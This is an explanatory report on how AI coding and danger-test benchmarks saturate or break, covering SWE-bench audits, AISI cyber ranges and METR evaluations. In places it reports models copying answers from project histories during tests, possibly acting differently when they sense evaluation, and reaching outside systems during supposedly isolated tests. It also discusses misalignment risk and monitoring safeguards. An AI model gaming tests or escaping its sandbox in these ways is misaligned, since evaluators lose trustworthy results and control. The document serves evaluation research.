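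The exam has 544 questions in 136 families. Each family contains an original question and three variants, which change details such as names or the layout of a picture but require the same skill. Four people tried each original question without a calculator or other aids, and the researchers kept only those that at least three of them solved. They also removed 115 families after checking for ambiguous wording and wrong answers. Each model answered every question six times. The researchers used these results to estimate how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for a total of 16 correct answers.

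| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The top five models average 86 percent on the stricter measure, which also separates them much better. Under the default setting, the exam would have a saturation index of about 0.89 on single tries and about 0.48 on the stricter measure. The conclusion doesn't depend on α, because with the usual standard error R rises from 1.6, below the threshold of 1.96, to 2.9. The researchers recovered this information from the same answers, without writing harder questions.

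Small error rates add up over 16 answers, but the models got all 16 right more often than they would have if their errors were independent. With an independent 97.8 percent chance of getting each answer right, GPT-6.2 Astra would get all 16 right only 70 percent of the time, but it actually did so 92 percent of the time. Most of its mistakes were on about a dozen questions that it failed almost every time, so allowing it four tries instead of one raised its score only from 97.8 to 97.9 percent. Across all 18 models in the main comparison, about half of the shortfall on the stricter measure came from questions that a model always failed and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

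This weakens one of the paper's conclusions. Kelly and colleagues write that top models rarely fail these tasks for lack of underlying ability, because they solve nearly every family at least once. But a model meets that standard with one correct answer out of 16, on any of four different questions. A model that counts the mugs correctly in three pictures but always miscounts them in the fourth would meet it without showing that it can count the mugs in the fourth. Among the top 12 models, most of the families with any failure had exactly one troublesome question, and different models often failed the same one.

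About 73 percent of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture and miscounting objects. Many were near misses, such as a count off by one. In another 8 percent, the model answered the familiar version of a riddle and missed a detail the researchers had changed. A language model classified the errors by cause, and a second one gave the same classification in 84 percent of cases.

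Reasoning longer before answering helped much less with pictures than with text. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score on the stricter measure by 42 points for mathematical and rule-following questions but only 3 points for visual ones. People, by contrast, were most accurate on the visual questions and least accurate on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right.

The researchers kept a question for the exam only if at least one model in a test panel had failed it, so the exam overrepresents the models' blind spots and does not measure how often models fail in everyday use. Nearly all the models in the final comparison came out after the questions were complete, which makes their failures more informative.

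It also doesn't show that models are less reliable than people. The human volunteers were right 91 percent of the time on the original questions, which is lower than every leading model's single-try score. They didn't answer each question four times or try the variants. If their mistakes were independent, they would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21 percent of the time. Human mistakes probably cluster too, so the true figure may be much higher. Without repeated human trials, we can't tell whether a careful person would do better than 92 percent.

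## Withdrawn as defective: two coding benchmarks in 2026

On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it no longer reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark it had helped to make, and advised other developers to use SWE-Bench Pro instead. On 8 July it withdrew that advice. In both cases its audits had found many tasks on which a correct answer could fail. OpenAI's own models competed on both benchmarks.

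### How a repaired fault becomes a task

SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source projects written in Python. Users report a fault in such a project by opening an issue on the website GitHub. A programmer who has a repair submits it as a pull request, often with tests, which are short programs that check whether the code now works. Each SWE-bench task comes from an issue that a pull request resolved. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the repair, and has to write its own repair.

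The model has to pass two sets of tests, neither of which it sees. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the first set fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code, so it checks for the repair. The second set passes on both, so it checks that the model has not broken anything else.

This method can reject correct repairs, because programmers wrote the tests for one particular repair. In one SWE-bench task, a user reported that a setting in the machine-learning library scikit-learn had no effect. To pass the tests, a repair had to produce a warning message with the exact wording that the programmers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not see.

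To remove such tasks, OpenAI and the SWE-bench team had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of them. Three developers rated each task for the clarity of the issue and the fairness of the tests. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three found a serious problem, which eliminated 68.3 percent. It chose the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the remaining 540 or so. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2 percent on Verified, compared with 16 percent on the original. Verified contained a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as would be expected if the screening had removed impossible ones.

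### The February audit

Developers routinely reported Verified scores when they released new models, but by early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company checked whether the remaining failures reflected the models' limitations. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. The reviewers judged 82 of the 138 tasks, or 59.4 percent, to be flawed.

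In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow because they required details of the original repair that a correct solution doesn't need. In one task, a program that draws diagrams of code had to take account of Python's type hints. The tests tried to load a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentioned, so any solution without a function of that name failed. In another 26 tasks, the tests were too wide and checked for behavior the issue didn't describe. For example, one pull request had fixed three bugs, but the task described only one. The other seven tasks had miscellaneous problems.

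The 82 tasks make up 16.4 percent of the benchmark. An earlier independent review for the research group Epoch AI, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), estimated an error rate of 5 to 10 percent. Brand and Denain examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading systems could solve, and found 14 invalid. For the upper figure, they applied this rate to tasks that only one or two of the systems had solved. They therefore assumed that a task was sound if most of the leading systems passed it. OpenAI counted a task as flawed if its tests rejected many correct solutions, even if some models passed, which may explain much of the difference between the two estimates.

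Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed" but repeats the 5 to 10 percent estimate, and Epoch still runs 484 of the tasks. OpenAI's audit examined only tasks that o3 often failed, so it was unlikely to find the opposite fault, tests that accept wrong answers.

### The 84 percent ceiling

If no model could fairly solve any of the 82 flawed tasks, the highest fair score was 418 out of 500, or 83.6 percent. The best model, at 80.9 percent, was less than three points below that. The benchmark would then have been nearly saturated, although models appeared to have 19 points left to gain.

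However, GPT-5.2 had already solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If a model with a score of 80.9 percent had solved 31 of the 82 flawed tasks, it would still have failed about 45 of the other 418, so faulty tests can't explain all of its failures.

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9 percent, averaged over five runs. Even if the model solved all 418 of the other tasks, it must also have passed at least 51 of the flawed ones. One commenter in a forum discussion of *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* had assumed that scores would level off well below 100 percent and doubted that 93.9 was possible. The score fits Brand and Denain's estimate, which implies a ceiling of 90 to 95 percent. It could also fit OpenAI's estimate if the model had memorised some of the repairs.

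### Looking for memorised answers

Verified's tasks and their fixes are public, so they probably appear in the training data of most large models. OpenAI had warned of this contamination in 2024. Memorisation especially helps on a flawed task because it can supply the detail the issue leaves out. The tests for one task, from the web framework Django, require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. While working on this task, GPT-5.2 wrote that Django had probably added such a parameter in version 4.1 or 4.2.

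OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview on every task for signs of memorization. GPT-5 was given the correct repair and had up to 15 turns to draw out what each model had memorized. A second model rated how much each answer revealed. In the strongest cases, another check confirmed that GPT-5's questions had not given away too much.

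All three models had memorised details of some tasks. GPT-5.2 produced one exact repair from a short piece of the issue, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment in the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a repair, including the line numbers, from only the task's identification number. This is the most convincing example, because nobody could work out a repair from an identification number. But OpenAI published selected examples rather than a count of memorised tasks, so the examples don't show how much memorisation raised any model's score. A model may also reproduce a repair under persistent questioning without using it in an ordinary test.

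Anthropic instead examined the solutions that models wrote during the test. A Claude model compared each solution with the original repair and estimated the probability that it came from memory. Anthropic told the Claude model to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program searched for copied comments. If either method flagged any attempt by any of the models being compared, Anthropic removed the task, then recalculated the scores.

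At Anthropic's usual setting, this removed 8 to 15 percent of the tasks from each of three SWE-bench versions. Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6, which was 13.1 points on Verified, shrank by no more than 3.5 points on any of them. Anthropic concluded that memorisation did not explain the improvement. The evidence supports this, but doesn't show that the 93.9 percent score is free of memorisation. A model might have memorised only the name of a required function and written the rest itself. That would be enough to pass some narrow tests, and a comparison of the code could easily miss it. Anthropic also acknowledges that its analysis is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder tasks.

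### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro because the same questioning had turned up fewer and less serious cases of memorisation there. Scale AI built the benchmark from larger repairs in more varied projects. In its paper, *SWE-Bench Pro*, Scale AI says it reduced the risk of contamination by choosing public code under copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. The best models at first scored about 23 percent, compared with over 70 percent on Verified.

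The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent within eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit that followed. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then had reviewed in two ways. In one, AI agents inspected the code and ran tests before a researcher made the final decision, classifying 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each task and classified 249 as broken, or 34.1 percent.

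Some faults had also appeared in Verified, such as overly strict tests and requirements missing from the instructions. Other instructions were misleading. In one example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description specified one space but the hidden test required two. Other tests checked too little and accepted incomplete repairs. OpenAI retracted its recommendation 135 days after making it.

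Scale AI had argued for keeping some ambiguity. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* lists the removal of ambiguous or underspecified issues among the shortcomings of earlier benchmarks. Programmers do have to deal with vague requests, but they can usually ask what the user meant. A hidden test may accept only one of several sensible interpretations, so failing it doesn't show that the model handles ambiguity badly.

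### How models pass broken tasks

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro, 80.3 percent, was higher than the share of tasks that either review counted as sound. The model passed about 587 of the 731 tasks, so it must have passed many broken ones.

| | Agents and a researcher | Five engineers per task |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Highest score without passing any of them | 72.6% | 65.9% |
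| Broken tasks passed at a score of 80.3%, at least | 56 | 105 |
| Tasks whose main fault was a test that checked too little | 30 | 69 |

The last row shows that lenient tests, which accept incomplete work, probably explain only part of the excess. Even if the model passed every task whose main fault was a lenient test, it must also have passed at least 26 other broken tasks by the first count, or 36 by the second. A few of these may have had lenient tests as a secondary fault. To pass the rest, the model must have met a requirement that the instructions omitted or misstated. It could have inferred the requirement from the surrounding code, guessed it, or remembered the original repair.

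A model could also look up the repair during the test. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, found this problem when it adopted the benchmark. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that models in some test setups could find the repair in the project's stored history or download it from GitHub. CAIS hid the history and blocked GitHub, but warned that more powerful models might find other ways to get the repair. Looking up the repair differs from contamination because the answer need not be in the training data, and it is easier to detect because the model's commands are on record.

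Datacurve, a company with a rival coding benchmark, tried to measure how often SWE-Bench Pro's tests wrongly reject or accept a solution. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve had a language model judge solutions to 30 randomly chosen tasks. The official tests had rejected 24 percent of the solutions the model judged correct and accepted 8.5 percent of those it judged wrong. At those rates, a model that solved every task would score 76 percent, less than the best model actually scored. The rates therefore can't apply equally to all models and tasks, and 30 tasks is a small sample.

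### Who did the judging

OpenAI had a clear interest in the July result, because its new model was about 15 points behind Anthropic's on SWE-Bench Pro and it would benefit if people stopped trusting the test. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* notes that the retraction coincided with the release of GPT-5.6 Sol. That model scored 64.6 percent, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored about 80. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) attributes the record of 80.3 percent to Fable 5, running on Anthropic's own setup. Setup can make a large difference to scores. CAIS found that GPT-5.4 nano scored 37 percent with a basic set of tools and 52 percent with OpenAI's.

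This objection is weaker against the February audit, in which OpenAI criticised a benchmark it had helped to make and reported contamination in its own model. Anyone can check the individual examples in both audits by seeing, for instance, whether a test loads a function that the issue never mentions. The estimate that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro is broken requires more trust, because OpenAI designed the filter and the detailed reviews covered only the 286 tasks the filter flagged. Faults may remain among the other 445.

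In mid-June, Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had replaced SWE-Bench Pro with Datacurve's DeepSWE in its coding index. According to The Decoder, it did so because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. After the change, OpenAI's coding agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's agent with Claude Opus 4.8, at 73. Anthropic's agent with Claude Fable 5 came first with 77. The choice of benchmark can change which company appears to be ahead, but these results don't show that the faults in SWE-Bench Pro caused Fable 5's lead on that benchmark. A fairer comparison would rescore the models in the same setup, using only the sound tasks.

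DeepSWE soon attracted a similar complaint. Epoch AI describes it as 113 tasks written from scratch, with graders that check what the code does rather than how it is written. In September, Anthropic objected that the hidden tests often suited only one reference solution and had rejected valid work by Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 67.4 percent. Datacurve's own check had found that the tests rejected only 1.1 percent of correct solutions. Both companies had a stake in the benchmark's reputation, so an independent review of the disputed solutions would be better evidence than either claim.

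### What developers report now

OpenAI did not name a replacement for SWE-Bench Pro but called for new benchmarks that experienced software developers write specifically to test models. Anthropic dropped Verified from its September 2026 report on Fable 5.1 but still reported a score of 81.2 percent on SWE-Bench Pro. It also reported results on DeepSWE, FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench 4.0, which sets engineering and scientific tasks that a model does by typing commands.

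FrontierCode, from the software company Cognition, tests whether a project's maintainers could accept a change without further editing. Maintainers wrote its tasks, and the grading covers code quality as well as the tests. A model fails if it changes a file outside the task's scope, even if the change is useful. Anthropic says this rule is why Fable 5.1 scored lower at higher effort, since it then made more small changes that nobody had requested. Some users would welcome those changes, so even a carefully written benchmark depends on a judgment about what counts as good work.

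Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* records three changes of tests in six months. The index began in May 2026 with a subset of SWE-Bench Pro, switched to DeepSWE in June and to FrontierCode in October, and in November adopted a new version of FrontierCode with 132 unpublished tasks. Models can use the internet, but they score zero on any attempt in which they are found to have looked up the original repair. A program and a language model check for this. Old and new index scores can't be compared to measure a model's progress since May because they come from different tasks, so measuring it would require running the older model on the current tasks.

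## When models pass the tests meant to rule out danger

To compare models, researchers used the coding benchmarks that OpenAI dropped in 2026. Developers and governments also run danger tests, which check whether a model could do serious harm, for example by breaking into company networks, helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out AI research without supervision. A failure on such a test is reassuring. During 2026 the best models passed several of them, and evaluators had to work out what they could still conclude.

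### The rule-out argument

The argument from a failed test to a safe model has three premises:

1. The test is easier than the harmful task, so any model that could do the task would pass.
2. The evaluators saw the model's best work. They gave it suitable tools, enough time and enough attempts, and switched off any safeguards that would make it refuse.
3. The model failed.

If all three are true, the model can't do the harmful task, just as someone who can't swim one length of a pool can't swim the English Channel. But most people who can swim a length couldn't swim the Channel, so swimming a length is very weak evidence that someone could.

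A pass reveals less when harmless models often pass too. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20 percent chance that a new model could carry out some harmful task. A model that could do it would pass their test 95 percent of the time, and a model that couldn't would pass 10 percent of the time. A failure then lowers the probability to about 1 percent, and a pass raises it to 70 percent. Now suppose models improve until even those that can't do the harmful task pass 90 percent of the time. A pass then raises the probability only from 20 to 21 percent. Once nearly every new model passes, the test doesn't support concluding either that a model is dangerous or that it is safe.

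Saturation is a bigger problem for a danger test than for a progress benchmark. If five chatbots all score 98 percent on a set of mathematics problems, nobody can tell from the scores which is best, but all five can clearly solve such problems. If five models all pass a danger test, the evaluators can no longer use it to rule out danger, which is what they built it to do. Faulty grading is also worse in a danger test. Hidden tests as narrow as those OpenAI's audits found would make a model look worse at coding than it is, but in a danger test they would make it look safer than it is.

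Evaluators can't just write harder questions, as benchmark makers do, because a danger test has to be easier than the harm it is meant to rule out. Failing a harder test doesn't rule out the harm, since a model that can't break into the best-defended bank in the world might still be able to break into a hospital. As models improve, evaluators run out of tests that are easier than the harm but still hard enough that the model fails them. A model that passes a test as hard as the harmful task can probably do the task.

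### The first simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests models on cyber ranges, which it describes as simulated networks whose weaknesses experts have arranged into a chain. The model starts with access to the network and has to work through the chain without help. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it.

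In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from AISI, reports that it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI cautioned that its ranges had no defenders and did not penalize models for setting off alarms, so the result showed only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks.

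AISI was equally careful in interpreting a failure. Mythos Preview could not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. But it got stuck in the part of the network with ordinary office computers, so AISI learned little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. AISI had also limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and the model was still making progress near that limit. AISI therefore may not have seen the best the model could do, which put the second premise in doubt.

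A newer version of Mythos Preview later finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Small numbers of attempts are another reason for caution about failures, because a model that succeeds 26 percent of the time has a 5 percent chance of failing ten times in a row. An attacker may need only one success. Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested, which makes their results harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this as a limitation of its own safety argument.

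### Zero Energy

AISI predicted in April that ranges without defences would soon stop separating the best models, and then built a series of harder ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company network with strong security controls. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) explains that the range's designers did not plant a way in, so a model has to discover one. The range took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

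| Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

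The difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones could be luck. If they were equally good, the newer one would still lead by at least this much about 18 percent of the time. The December results are much clearer. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, which implies, with 95 percent confidence, that it succeeds at least 78 percent of the time under the same conditions.

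Those conditions favoured the model. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result therefore doesn't show that a member of the public could use the released version to break into a real company. Switching off safeguards is still right for a danger test, because testers can rule out a danger only if they have seen the best the model can do.

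GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy was evidence that it couldn't break into a well-secured network unaided. The range can't provide that reassurance about GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra, because both passed. It can still rank them, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A pass on Zero Energy is also more informative than a pass on The Last Ones, because Zero Energy is much closer to a real attack. But it doesn't show how either model would do against a network with active defenders.

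AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". AISI's earlier forecasts of model progress had also been too slow. It measures the length of a cyber task by the time a human expert would need, and tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every eight months. In February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that trend too. A range with tasks eight times as long as today's models can manage would last three doublings, which is 24 months at the first rate and about 14 at the second. At the second rate, the length doubles about once in the five months it took to build Zero Energy.

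### What developers reported about their own tests

Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cyber ability if it can find unknown flaws in many well-secured real systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-secured targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" this level because the model's preliminary results were so strong. It later rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical. AISI said the Zero Energy results supported OpenAI's view of both models.

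By then, ExploitBench, one of OpenAI's own cyber benchmarks, could no longer help rule out danger. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100 percent on the original version and 39 percent on a version that OpenAI rebuilt from flaws found in the previous three months. The older flaws may have been easier, or the model may have learned about them in training. The rebuilt version can rank models again, but a score of 39 percent doesn't rule out much, because an attacker who fails against six targets in ten can keep trying others.

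Irregular, an outside evaluator, found a similar pattern in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model solved 63 percent of the easy challenges on real software and hardware, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14 and 17 percent at each level. Neither model solved any challenge at the highest level, Elite. This result is reassuring only about attacks at least as hard as the Elite challenges, because a model could do a great deal of damage with easier attacks.

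Anthropic had the same trouble with tests of whether its models could automate AI research and development (R&D). An independent commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company kept its estimate of this risk at "low", but with less confidence because its best task-based tests had saturated. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It also changed its thresholds for automated R&D and for new biological and chemical weapons.

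### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI agents, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and skilled professionals attempt them too. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.

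To estimate it, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. One can write the curve as

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 4 hours and b = 1, the model should complete 80 percent of one-hour tasks, 50 percent of four-hour tasks and 20 percent of sixteen-hour tasks.

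The method needs tasks both shorter and longer than the length at which a model succeeds half the time, and METR was running out of long ones. METR (2026) wrote in its February progress report that even an expanded set was "nearly saturated". When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The formula shows why. Suppose a model completes 80 percent of the sixteen-hour tasks, the longest available. Its time horizon is 64 hours if b = 1 and about 161 hours if b = 0.6. Shorter tasks help to estimate b only if success declines in the same way at every length, which it doesn't. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for them. Raising a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore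 a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Checking how success declines beyond sixteen hours would require longer tasks.

A long time horizon also doesn't show that a model could do a dangerous job of the same length. METR's tasks are self-contained and have results that a computer can score, while most real work depends on background knowledge and on judgments about what to do next. Models can already do some very long, well-defined tasks. METR (2026) noted that by June they could recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, work that would take people weeks.

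METR published an update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that measuring them is becoming more difficult. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises press coverage of it. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse where the work called for judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI models, its staff considered none of the tests useful. This again allows something like a rule-out argument, since a system that automated AI research would probably need to design good tests. But the score is now the opinion of METR's employees, and it provides little evidence about harms that don't require such judgment.

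### A test that could not set an upper limit

The rule-out argument failed most clearly in METR's June 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5. METR (2026) chose 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests. METR concluded that it could not set an upper limit with these tasks and would need more hard ones to set it by testing alone.

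METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misread subtle instructions and make poor choices in an open-ended research task. The results also fitted the trend from earlier models, and Anthropic supplied a little more evidence. This is a reasonable basis for a judgment, but much weaker than a failed test would have been. METR said a more confident assessment would take more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

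### METR's October review

The same weakness affects arguments about whether models might do harm on their own initiative. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that catastrophic harm from misalignment was unlikely as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

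A safety argument that rests mainly on a model's limited ability can weaken sharply when a later model is more capable. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a model is able to cause a catastrophe, a 20 percent chance that it would try if it could, and a 30 percent chance that the safeguards would then fail. The overall risk is 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.3 percent. If a later model is certainly able, the risk rises to 6 percent, twenty times as high, even though its training and safeguards are no worse. To keep the risk at 0.3 percent, the developer would have to cut the product of the other two probabilities to a twentieth of what it was. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic argues in its own report only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe in the worst case, where a model is misaligned throughout and nobody has noticed.

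Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it removed nothing. Their conclusion is still plausible for the models of July 2026, but applying it to a more capable model would require new evidence about what that model can't do, or better evidence about its training and safeguards.

### Evidence from experts, trials and incidents

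As models have begun to pass the tests meant to rule out danger, evaluators have turned to other evidence, most commonly expert judgment. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI R&D.

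Experts can consider things that no test measures, such as how a company's researchers use a model each day, but outsiders may be unable to check their reasoning. Anthropic gave METR extensive internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping its competitors. Experts with the same evidence can also disagree about where a threshold lies. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

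For biological weapons, the important question is whether a person gets further with a model than without one. Researchers come closer to measuring this with uplift trials, which compare people who use the model for a task with people who don't. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited "concerning results" from such trials as a reason for the company's strong biological safeguards, in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. A worrying result is useful even when ordinary tests have saturated, but researchers need a large trial before they can treat a result as reassuring. If a model raised people's success rate from 10 to 25 percent, a trial with 30 people in each group would detect the difference only about a third of the time. Researchers also can't ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so they use a harmless substitute and have to argue that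 the result carries over.

Records of real incidents avoid that problem, but they exist only after something has gone wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into outside companies' systems during tests that were supposed to be isolated from the internet. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 records of the models' work, but that search missed a set of records containing the fourth, from January 2026. A wider search of about 481 million records found the same four and nothing as serious. The incidents prove that the models could get into those systems. The absence of worse incidents is weaker evidence of what the models can't do, because a model may never have had the opportunity, and the first search shows that a company can overlook an incident in its own records.

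### Treating the ability as present

When OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had Critical ability, it prepared safeguards as if the model did. OpenAI describes monitoring the model's complete work, including its written reasoning, and training the model to be more cautious with users who seem likely to misuse it. This is the best of the four responses when the possible harm is very large, because a saturated test can no longer lead to false reassurance.

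This approach has drawbacks. Some models that developers restrict will turn out to be harmless, and people who defend networks may lose access to useful help. The approach also shifts the burden of proof to the safeguards, which have to hold against the most determined user, not just the typical one. KataGo beat nearly everyone but still lost to an opponent trained to defeat it. Safeguards can also fail without an attack. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that one of its filters for chemical and biological misuse had a gap that the company didn't notice for eleven months.

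A developer also can't enforce safeguards on a model that people download and run themselves. In AISI's 2025 evaluations, downloadable models were six to ten months behind the leading ones in cyber ability, and the gap had narrowed by February 2026. AISI cautioned that these results do not predict how soon downloadable models will match the more recent advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

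## Who declares a domain finished, and what they gain by leaving

The people who called an end to the games and coding benchmarks in this table all had systems of their own competing in them.

| Domain | Who called an end | Evidence | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 1997 | IBM | Six games | No, the machine never played again |
| Checkers, 2007 | University of Alberta team | Proof by computer | Largely, though they must recompute most of it |
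| Limit poker, 2015 | University of Alberta team and a programmer | Calculated exploitability | With effort, since the run took 900 core-years |
| Go, 2017 | DeepMind | Matches against two top players | Only on similar programs |
| Six-player poker, 2019 | The developers of Pluribus | 20,000 hands against professionals | No, the code is secret |
| StarCraft II, 2019 | DeepMind | 90 ranked games | Only from recordings |
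| Dota 2, 2019 | OpenAI | 12 straight wins over professional teams | During four days of public play, then only from recordings |
| SWE-bench Verified, 2026 | OpenAI | Audit of 138 tasks | In part, since the tasks are public |
| SWE-Bench Pro, 2026 | OpenAI | Audit of 286 flagged tasks | In part, since the tasks are public |

Outside checks are more valuable when the people giving a verdict have an interest in the outcome, though that interest doesn't make the verdict wrong. The two Alberta results are the only ones where outsiders can repeat the whole argument. Other groups can also keep using a benchmark after someone declares it finished. Epoch AI still runs most of SWE-bench Verified, and Anthropic still reports scores on SWE-Bench Pro.

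### Why researchers and sponsors leave

Publishing rewards new records. *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, a 2025 paper on what benchmark scores can justify, describes an "iron rule" of machine learning: researchers justify a new method largely by showing that it beats the best previous score on a benchmark. If the best score is already 99 percent, the next method can gain at most one point, and a study of what the winning system still gets wrong may set no record. But the rule doesn't always drive people away, and the attack on KataGo was new because most people thought Go was settled.

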